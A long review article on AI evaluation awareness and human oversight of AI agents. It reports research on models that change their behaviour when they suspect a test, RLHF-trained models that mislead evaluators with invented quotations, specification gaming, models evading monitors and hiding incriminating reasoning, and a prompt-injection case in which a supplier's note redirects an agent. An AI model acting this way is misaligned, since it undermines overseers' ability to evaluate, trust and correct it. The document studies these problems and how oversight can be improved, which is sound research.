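Researchers gave three open reasoning models harmful requests in pairs. One version of each request named a plausible website and the other an obviously fake one. A separate AI model picked out passages of reasoning which suggested that the model thought it was being tested. The researchers then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise such passages, and it was right at least 92.7% of the time. They also edited each model to strengthen or weaken the pattern the probe had found. In the model QwQ-32B, the share of responses showing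 awareness of being tested rose from 17.7% to 57.9% when the pattern was strengthened and fell below 1% when it was weakened.

The main experiment used 150 pairs of harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from Stanford University and forging one from "Test University". The table gives the share of tasks each model carried out, first for real names and then for invented ones.

| Model | Unedited | Awareness weakened | Awareness strengthened |
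|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36%, 70% | 29%, 53% | 56%, 85% |
| Qwen3 | 20%, 38% | 42%, 68% | 22%, 42% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12%, 21% | 9%, 15% | 28%, 40% |

Strengthening awareness of being tested made QwQ and Distill-Qwen more willing to do harm, whereas an employer would expect a watched employee to behave better. Abdelnabi and Salem suggest that a model may try to please the examiner, or may ignore consequences because it treats them as unreal. Weakening Qwen3's awareness, by contrast, doubled its compliance with the real-name requests, perhaps because suspicion of a test had made it more cautious.

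But strengthening Qwen3's awareness of being tested also raised its compliance, just as weakening it did. Part of the effect may therefore come from the editing itself, which could disturb a model's refusals for reasons unrelated to tests. An equally large edit in an arbitrary direction would help to check this.

The measure is also crude because filling in the form for a document-making tool counted as compliance, even if the resulting forgery carried a disclaimer. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3 wrote a fake celebrity endorsement and added a note that it was fictional. When the requests called for text instead of actions, the edits made no significant difference to compliance, possibly because the AI judge missed partial refusals.

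### Does awareness cause better behaviour?

Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can give a misleading picture of how awareness of a test affects behavior. Strengthening QwQ's awareness raised its compliance with requests. Yet before any editing, QwQ carried out 16.4% of requests when its reasoning showed awareness and 38.8% when it did not. The two results come from different sets of tasks, but a likely explanation, offered by Abdelnabi and Salem, is that the requests that aroused no suspicion were less harmful. A blatantly harmful request looks like a test and also gets refused, so awareness and refusal would go together even if neither caused the other.

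One way researchers intervene is to add or remove statements about testing in a model's written reasoning, then let the model continue from there. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such experiment changed how often models took covert actions, while another had at most small effects on the answers of open reasoning models.

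The kind of test a model suspects may explain some of this disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates suspicion of a capabilities test from suspicion of a safety test by adding and removing statements of each in Qwen3-32B's reasoning. According to its subtitle, capabilities framing predicts compliance. A model has a reason to finish the task if it expects to be graded on skill, but a reason to refuse if it expects to be graded on caution, so averaging the two cases could produce almost any result.

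The other way is to suppress the internal pattern, as Abdelnabi and Salem did. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic test of this kind, in which suppressing awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to misbehave in some staged scenarios. Anthropic repeated the test on Claude Opus 4.6. Its report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, describes modest increases in certain kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and limited effects elsewhere.

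This could mean that Opus 4.6 is less safe in ordinary use than in tests. Anthropic also offers a more reassuring interpretation: the model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, and would do the same with a real criminal's request. If so, the experimenters switched off a working safeguard. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be hard to find out which is true. One could check whether the model becomes equally suspicious of real attempts at misuse.

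A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a comparison of 25 models in which only five had a compliance gap above 1%. The gap is the difference between how often a model complies when it infers that it is being observed and when it doesn't. Some AI models therefore do react to observation, but the effect varies between models and its direction can't be assumed.

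### Awareness that a model doesn't state

Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having another AI model search the reasoning trace for statements such as "this may be a test". They report the results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks. Donnelly and colleagues cite a result from the UK government's AI Security Institute showing that counts of such statements can be misleading.

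| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A developer who looked only at the bottom row would report that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. The top row has a weakness too, because asking the model about testing may raise a suspicion it didn't have while working.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six open models said about being tested with their internal activity. Given a random test prompt and a random everyday one, a probe at the best point in each model rated the test prompt as more test-like over 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and such signs were hardly more common on the prompts that the probe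 rated as most test-like. The correlation between the probe's ratings and stated awareness never exceeded 0.19. It couldn't have been very high because so few answers stated awareness, but in four of the six models it was also no better than for an arbitrary direction in the model's activity.

The same study followed Olmo3, a family of models whose developers release the intermediate versions. The internal distinction between tests and ordinary conversations existed before the models learned to follow instructions, and it became clearer once they did. In the larger Olmo3 model, signs of awareness of being tested appeared in 0.9% of answers at the start, 3.4% after training on example answers and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. This can happen without anyone deliberately teaching the model about tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary,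 Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that awareness also increases with model size.

Probes meant to detect a model's awareness of being evaluated may instead detect the layout of the prompt. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* notes that benchmark questions have a standard layout and everyday requests don't. When its researchers partly controlled for layout and genre, the probes mostly responded to layout. This is a serious objection to studies such as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, which takes a probe's success on safety tests as a sign that the tests look artificial to the model.

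To check detection methods, researchers need to know which prompts a model actually treated as tests. Donnelly and colleagues therefore built a model that adds the sign § to an answer when it treats the prompt as a test, but seldom mentions testing in its reasoning. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to a set of multiple-choice exam questions, 14.8% of answers to real users' messages and 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests. When the instructions stated that an evaluation was under way, the sign appeared in 94.3% of answers to the harmful requests, so it seems to depend on the idea of being tested and not just on the subject of the question.

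The team then tried ten probes and two other ways of reading the model's internal activity, and none reliably predicted the sign. Their artificially trained model may differ from an ordinary one, but Donnelly and colleagues consider it an easy case because it relies on such obvious clues. Nobody can yet reliably tell from a single answer whether a model treated the prompt as a test without mentioning it.

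### What developers report about newer models

Newer AI models have mostly become more likely to say that they think they are being tested. The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* reports rates of 10% to 15% in behavioural audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 says this significantly more often than its predecessors. Bharadwaj summarises research by the company Goodfire and the UK institute that found a similar rise in newer open models and concluded that it inflates their measured safety. However, *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no such statements from most of the open models it tested on scenarios designed to tempt them into misbehaving.

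Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and says the model doesn't always state when it thinks it is being tested. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Astra's outputs also expressed much more awareness of being tested than Sol's, according to Transformer. OpenAI warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and names this awareness as one reason. Astra may well be safer, but these tests can't show how much of the difference would remain in a setting it didn't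 recognise as a test.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which makes that reasoning less dependable as evidence. It also states that Astra can sometimes evade the company's monitors when instructed to. Most of the evidence on evasion comes from tests in which OpenAI gave Astra that instruction, so it doesn't show how often Astra evades monitors without being told to.

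### Training a model to win approval

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a common way to train language models. People judge a sample of answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the main model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people sometimes approve wrong answers that look right, the training rewards the main model for producing such answers.

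Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens under ordinary training, where nobody was trying to make the model deceptive. In one task, the model answered a question about a passage several pages long by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a difficult puzzle.

For the reading questions, the researchers tried two sources of approval. One was specific to the task and imitated the judgments of people who had evaluated similar answers and arguments without a time limit. The other was general and came from a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, the researchers had too few human judgments to learn from, so they built a substitute. Evaluators in a pilot had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the training rewarded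 any program that passed the two easiest tests in the collection. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as strongly as different people's verdicts correlated with one another (0.59 compared with 0.63).

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, and ten engineering and computing students who knew the programming language. They had three minutes for each reading question, with the passage in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run on their own tests. For each task, they judged answers to 250 questions without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. They earned more for correct judgments.

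| | Reading, task-specific approval | Reading, general approval | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' wrong verdicts | 42.9% to 58.5% | 40.8% to 48.2% | 31.3% to 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% to 65.1% | 46.7% to 70.2% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely rose in any of the three cases. The bottom row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so changes in which questions it could answer don't distort the result. Evaluators caught 59% of wrong answers to the reading questions before the model was trained on task-specific approval and 35% afterwards, and their verdicts overall became less accurate than random guessing.

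The first two rows also show that the evaluators became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more lenient. If true accuracy stayed the same, evaluators under task-specific approval accepted about 11 more wrong answers per 100 and rejected about five more right ones, which together make up the 15.6-point rise in wrong verdicts. In programming, nearly all of the increase came from accepting bad programs.

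Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds versus 540).

Before training, the models' defences of wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, the defences were more consistent, and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. The models' programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own quick tests, which the models had learned to write programs to pass. One program written after training passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but usually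 failed the evaluator's first test.

As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the unmeasured part of the work suffered, in this case correctness beyond what a hurried reader can check. Wen and colleagues have good evidence for this explanation, because when they rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled evaluators far less often. The problem was therefore the signal used for training rather than training on feedback in general.

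The experiment used small models that are now old, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. "Mislead" here describes the effect on people and doesn't imply that the models intended it. In the same study, a probe that detected a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly did little better than chance on these models.

### Later models that reason about their graders

Newer models sometimes discuss in their reasoning how their work will be graded, which Wen and colleagues' small models did not need to do. OpenAI calls this metagaming, and uses "oversight gaming" only when a model acts on such reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result is supposed to mean. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about grading, and judged that this had only modest effects on behaviour but was worth watching. The same model was much less likely than earlier ones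 to leave flawed code unreported, so reasoning about grading and greater honesty about mistakes can develop together.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* examined how often models exploit flaws in the way a task is scored. Models that reasoned for longer did so slightly more often, though the size of the increase varied greatly between models. The researchers could read only part of most models' reasoning, so they treat how often models stated that they were aware of exploiting a flaw as a lower bound on how often they were aware of it. Correcting the reasoning directly is risky because penalising a model for what a monitor sees there can teach the model to hide it.

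### Feedback on each step

Judging only the finished answer can reward bad work that looks good, so a natural remedy is to judge the steps. Suppose a problem asks how many pens are in two boxes of two, and a model adds the numbers instead of multiplying them. It gets the right answer, 4, by a method that will fail with three boxes. Step-by-step feedback marks the mistake in this solution, which outcome feedback would reward.

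*Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared feedback on each reasoning step (process feedback) with feedback on only the final answer (outcome feedback) in school arithmetic. Both led to similar numbers of wrong final answers, and outcome feedback needed less human labelling. However, getting correct steps as well as correct answers required process feedback or a model that had learned to imitate it. The best system reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning to 3.4%, from 14.0% in the best earlier work.

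Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems from competition mathematics. They had a model write many solutions to each problem and trained two other models to pick the best one. The model trained on people's judgments of individual steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, and the one trained only on final answers did so for 72.4%. This shows that step-by-step feedback makes a model better at picking correct solutions, but the comparison didn't test whether it also makes a model better at writing them.

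Both studies concern mathematics, where a competent person can check whether a step follows. Step-by-step feedback gives a grader more chances to notice a mistake, but it also creates more judgments that a model can learn to influence. If graders approve steps because they sound plausible, the problem that Wen and colleagues found could recur on a smaller scale. The steps of a business plan are harder to judge because there are no rules like those of algebra to check them against.

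### AI help for the graders

Another remedy is to give human graders an AI assistant that looks for faults. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained one to criticise computer code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also reported faults that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many bugs.

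In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues, but the judges couldn't read the passage. They chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, the opposite of how a more persuasive model affected Wen and colleagues' evaluators.

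The obvious difference is that in a debate, an opponent has a reason to expose a false quotation. Khan and colleagues also set no time limit for judges and let debaters support claims with quotations the system had verified, which prevents them from inventing evidence. Any of these differences could explain the better result.

Wen and colleagues criticize most research on AI assistance for graders for not testing it on subtle, misleading errors. A natural test would be to give their evaluators a critic or an opposing debater, keep the three-minute limit, and see whether the share of wrong answers accepted falls back from 65% towards 41%. A critic trained on human approval could raise that share, because its training would reward sounding right, just as the training of the model it was checking did.

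## Experiments on people who oversee machines

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiment only had to decide whether answers were right, and wrong answers were common. People who supervise machines at work usually have other tasks as well, and most of the results they see are correct. Experiments have found that people in this position miss a large share of faults, and that telling them to be careful does little to help.

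### Watching for rare faults

During the Second World War, British radar observers on aircraft missed more and more submarines the longer they watched their screens, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In the experiments he published in 1948, people watched the hand of a clock-like dial and reported its occasional jumps of two steps instead of one. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies Press, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

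Later experiments confirmed this vigilance decrement many times but pointed to different causes. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, discusses three possibilities. Observers may become worse at telling a signal from the background, less willing to report a doubtful one, or less likely to be looking at all. False alarms often fall along with detections, as one would expect if people were reporting less or looking less. A clearer display would help observers who can't tell the difference, but not those whose attention has wandered.

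The rarity of a target also affects how well people detect it. In a 1969 experiment that the review describes, Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people rows of six disks and asked them to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. The share of such rows ranged from 2% to 36%. When these rows were more common, people detected more of them but also raised more false alarms.

A command awaiting approval stays there until somebody answers it, unlike a signal on a radar screen. The reviewer can't miss it by looking away, but she can approve it without reading it, so automation complacency is a closer parallel than missed radar signals. In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple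 practice doesn't remove it. They found similar results for automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice instead of checking. This bias leads people to overlook problems the machine didn't flag and to follow wrong recommendations. Neither training nor instructions prevented it, and it affected teams as well as individuals.

### Code that looked right

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people oversee an AI agent that writes code. Each of the 36 participants knew at least basic Python and used the agent for six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a visible failure, which made the supplied tests fail and came with a comment pointing out the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, which the supplied tests didn't detect. The researchers had told participants that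 passing these tests didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement.

In one task, the agent had to write code that added up a member's charges and subtracted any refunds. The silently defective version ignored refunds, so it would still show a total of £30 for a member who had paid £30 and been fully refunded. Anyone who tried that case, or read the relevant lines closely, could have found the mistake.

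Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 18 of 35 in the second, or 39% overall. They had rarely skipped checking altogether. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
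| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without going through all these steps. The most common failure came early, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own code without considering what might be wrong with it. In five tasks, people saw output that revealed the defect but didn't realise what it meant. People made some kind of check in 92% of these tasks, so a manager who only counted checks would overestimate how many tasks were properly overseen.

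Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence for 43 of the defects they missed, and for 34 of those (79%) they gave a 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better indicator, since participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of that difference must be time spent on the repair. But participants also went without typing for a larger share of the time on successful tasks (62% compared with 43%), which suggests they were reading or thinking, although they may also have been waiting for the agent.

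People's ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more useful than their confidence. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and finding the defect may have made them feel more thorough.

More skilled programmers seemed to fix more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Success varied even more by defect, from 8% for code that wrongly merged back-to-back classes in a timetable to 75% for the ignored refunds. A different set of defects could easily have produced an average well above or below 39%.

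### After a visible failure

Dissanayake and colleagues also examined whether a visible failure made people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that a failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success may be enough to relax it again.

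If the benefit of a visible failure simply wore off, participants should have gone back to fixing roughly 40% of silent defects, as they did when the silent defect came before the visible failure in the same round. Instead they fixed 1 in 11 (9%). Only six people contributed to the lower figure, so they may have been unusually weak reviewers. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of each task, but they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

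### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's coding study, in which the company replaced the text of one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command, was much larger but asked less of each of its 1,053 paid testers. Anthropic reports that they refused the command 143 times, a detection rate of 13.6%. The company's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The reported counts also show how often the two agreed:

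| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the automated check, 943 commands would have been stopped instead of 937. Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the automated check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. They were therefore least useful where the automated check had failed, as happens when nurses double-check each other's work but make overlapping mistakes. Under the costs assumed in the worked example of 1,000 commands, reviewing everything is no longer worthwhile once the detection rate falls below about 35%, and these testers were far below that.

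Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. Unless the timing was random, testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and they might have missed the command early in a session too. Some of the decline may also have come from testers reasonably expecting the next prompt to be harmless after seeing 50 harmless ones.

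The low stakes of a test environment probably lowered the detection rate. Testers could also have assumed that the organisers wouldn't let them do any damage, even though they knew somebody was evaluating them. Developers protecting their own work may well do better than 13.6%, but we can't reliably estimate how much better from this experiment.

Planting only one dangerous command per person keeps such commands rare, as they are in ordinary work, and makes testers less likely to realise what the study is about. With over a thousand testers, chance alone is unlikely to have shifted the average by more than about two percentage points. But the design can't show whether the same people miss danger repeatedly, or whether catching one command makes someone look harder at the next. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the automated check blocked in this study,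 so the comparison covers detection rates but not false alarm rates. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

Anthropic announced the result while making the automated check its default, and it has an interest in agents that can run for hours without stopping. An outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions, and a gap of 75 percentage points is too large to dismiss as a favourable reading of ambiguous data. The company's interest is a greater concern in its choice of what to compare, including which commands counted as clearly dangerous. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which proposes a competing approval system, reports that Anthropic's automated check blocked few of the dangerous commands in one set of tests, so the 89% figure may not apply to other kinds of danger.

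*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence that people often fail to notice when an agent is working against them. In the study, 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% of them noticed a problem.

### When a person improves on the machine

These studies measure how well people detect faults, but an overseer can also make a machine's work worse by rejecting good results. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that compared people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of people or AI alone.

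People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when the people were better at the task than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one experiment on classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. The combination also did relatively better at creating things than at making decisions, though few of the experiments involved creative tasks.

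A fairly competent reviewer can still do harm. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a reviewer can tell a right answer from a wrong one 70% of the time. If she overrules every answer she thinks is wrong, she corrects 7 of the 10 mistakes but also spoils 27 of the 90 right answers, which leaves 70 correct. She would do better to intervene only when she is very sure. But that requires knowing how good her own judgement is, and Dissanayake and colleagues' participants were often confident when they were wrong.

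Most of these experiments used AI systems that are now well out of date, and using advice to make a decision is different from approving an AI's action. Average accuracy is the wrong measure when one kind of mistake does far more harm than the other. A person who blocks 27 harmless commands and one that would have erased a hospital's records has done an excellent job, even though most of her refusals were mistakes.

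Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar problem in medicine. They gave 50 doctors difficult written cases. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who used only conventional sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained little from a tool that was better than they were at these cases.

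Doctors can also rely on AI too much. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The group that received planted errors in half of its AI recommendations scored about 73% on average, compared with about 85% for the group that received none. This agrees with Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion that training doesn't prevent automation bias, although the experiment had no untrained group to show whether the course reduced it.

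A large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025, had a much better result. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. In the other group, an AI system first estimated each woman's risk, then two radiologists read the highest-risk scans and one read the rest. Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the comparison group, and did 44% fewer readings. False alarms were about equally common in both groups. The trial shows that people and AI can do better together when the AI directs scarce human attention to the cases most likely to need it. Because the trial didn't test the AI system without radiologists, we can't tell from it how much they added.

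People can also help when a website misleads an agent. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined agents that use ordinary web pages, including some with manipulative designs such as hidden terms. Human supervision improved the results, mainly because people stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as failing to scroll through the full terms. But some participants missed actions because they had to keep switching between the agent's written plan and the screen where it was working. Stopping early works well when leaving a task unfinished does little harm, but it would be less helpful halfway through moving a company's accounts to a new system.

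### Feedback and planted faults

Mackworth found that telling people how they were doing could reduce or eliminate the vigilance decrement. A telephone call or a half-hour break could do the same, but urging them to pay special attention had no effect. *The vigilance decrement* also describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. An interruption may therefore help someone watching a dial even if it would harm someone writing an essay.

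Feedback may also have helped in the silent-defect study. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first round, and the share of silent defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%. Participants were no more likely to do an extra check than before, but more of their checks addressed the right risk. Their average confidence hardly changed. However, every participant received the feedback, so the improvement could have come from practice. One participant also reported suspecting a trap in the questions after seeing the results, so that person may have learned about the experiment rather than about code.

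Reviewers at work usually get no feedback on the faults they miss, because nobody knows which ones they missed. An employer can plant harmless faults and tell the reviewer afterwards whether she caught them. This also makes faults more frequent. If an agent proposes 1,000 commands, of which 20 are dangerous, adding 50 fake dangerous commands raises the share the reviewer should catch from 2% to nearly 7%. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect more signals when signals are more frequent. People who first practised with frequent signals also continued to do better after signals became rare.

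These older experiments had people watch for flashes, sounds or slightly larger disks, so they are only indirect evidence about overseeing AI agents. Planting more faults is also likely to cause more false alarms, as Baddeley and Colquhoun found. Planted faults work only if they resemble real dangers. If they are all commands that delete files, a reviewer may learn to look for deletions and approve a command that sends customer data to a stranger.

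### Fewer decisions and better information

Another way to counter approval fatigue is to ask people for fewer decisions, each about a larger piece of work. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. People may give plans more thought, but they may also reject a plan because they want a different design, so the figures don't show that reviewing plans helps people catch more dangers.

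The timing of checks also affects how long a task takes. If an agent has a 3% chance of making a mistake at each of 30 steps, only about 40% of runs will finish without one. A mistake at step 3 can spoil the next 27 steps if the user checks only at the end, but only 7 if she also checks after step 10 and catches it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses when to check by weighing the time users spend on checks against the time needed to find and correct a mistake and redo the later steps. They had 48 people supervise agents both with checks at the points the model chose and with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks reduced the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

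The experiment is good evidence against leaving all checking to the end. It compared a few well-placed checks only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show that they catch more faults than approving every action.

A reviewer also needs the right information, which a permission prompt may not contain. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file, and the agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks harmless, so the prompt gives the user no reason to refuse.

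Hossain and colleagues divided 80 volunteers among four versions of the approval screen. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests refused | Safe requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action as well | 56.7% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original rule and a full log | 67.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
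| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

The detection rate rose much more than the false alarm rate, so better information made reviewers better at telling unsafe requests from safe ones, not just more cautious. Most of the gain came from adding facts. Stating the consequence, for instance that the attachment contained raw invoice data, seemed to help further. The adjusted difference from the full log was 7.9 percentage points in its favour, but the interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When violations depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests both with the full log and with the screen that stated the consequence.

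Even with the short description, the volunteers detected unsafe requests at more than three times the rate of Anthropic's testers. The tasks differed in many ways, but one likely reason is that half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe and judging them was their only job. If the same rates applied to 1,000 commands, 20 of them dangerous, a reviewer using the best screen would catch 15 of the 20, block about 139 harmless commands, and need roughly nine hours. She would probably refuse fewer commands, both dangerous and harmless, when dangerous ones were that rare.

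A clear summary can also make people trust it too much. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people found an agent's errors faster with a redesigned record of its work, but Hossain and colleagues note that this design also increased false confidence. In Hossain and colleagues' own study, volunteers saw only correct statements of the consequences. In a separate test, the software meant to produce such statements detected 89.2% of violations. When it misses one, a reviewer may be worse off than if she had to read a log herself.

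### Reasoning before approval

Designers can also make people think before they accept a machine's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals with advice from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. People accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice immediately with an explanation, but they still accepted some of it. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced their acceptance of wrong advice.

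For an AI agent, the equivalent might be to ask the user what a command will change before she can approve it. The silent-defect study suggests that the question would have to be specific, because people who set out to check the code in general usually missed the fault. It would also have to be asked rarely, since someone who must explain 50 harmless commands in an afternoon will soon paste the same answer each time.

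## Usage records and interviews from deployed AI agents

Many developers who tire of approving an agent's commands turn on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 completed sessions used this setting in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rose to more than 40% by 750 sessions.

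More experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

The two trends are compatible because someone who approves each command can stop a bad one by refusing it, so she seldom needs to interrupt. Once she turns off approval requests, interrupting is her main way of stepping in. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, but the records can't show whether anyone was watching during the 91% of turns that weren't interrupted.

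The groups being compared also contain different people. The records cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent that often may have trusted it from the start, while more doubtful users may have left before they counted as experienced. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that new users started with manual approval because it was the default.

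### Why people interrupt and why agents pause

Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by the reason for stopping. The most common reasons, as shares of each kind of stop, were these:

| Why users interrupted | Why the agent stopped |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction (32%) | To offer a choice between approaches (35%) |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%) | To gather diagnostic information or test results (21%) |
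| They had enough help to continue alone (7%) | To clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%) |
| To take the next step themselves (7%) | To request missing credentials or access (12%) |
| To change the requirements (5%) | To get approval before acting (11%) |

At least 14% of interruptions had nothing to do with faults. The users had what they needed or wanted to do the next step themselves, so a rising interruption rate doesn't mean the agent's work is getting worse. Preventing harm isn't among the common reasons for interrupting, although some of the corrections may have prevented it.

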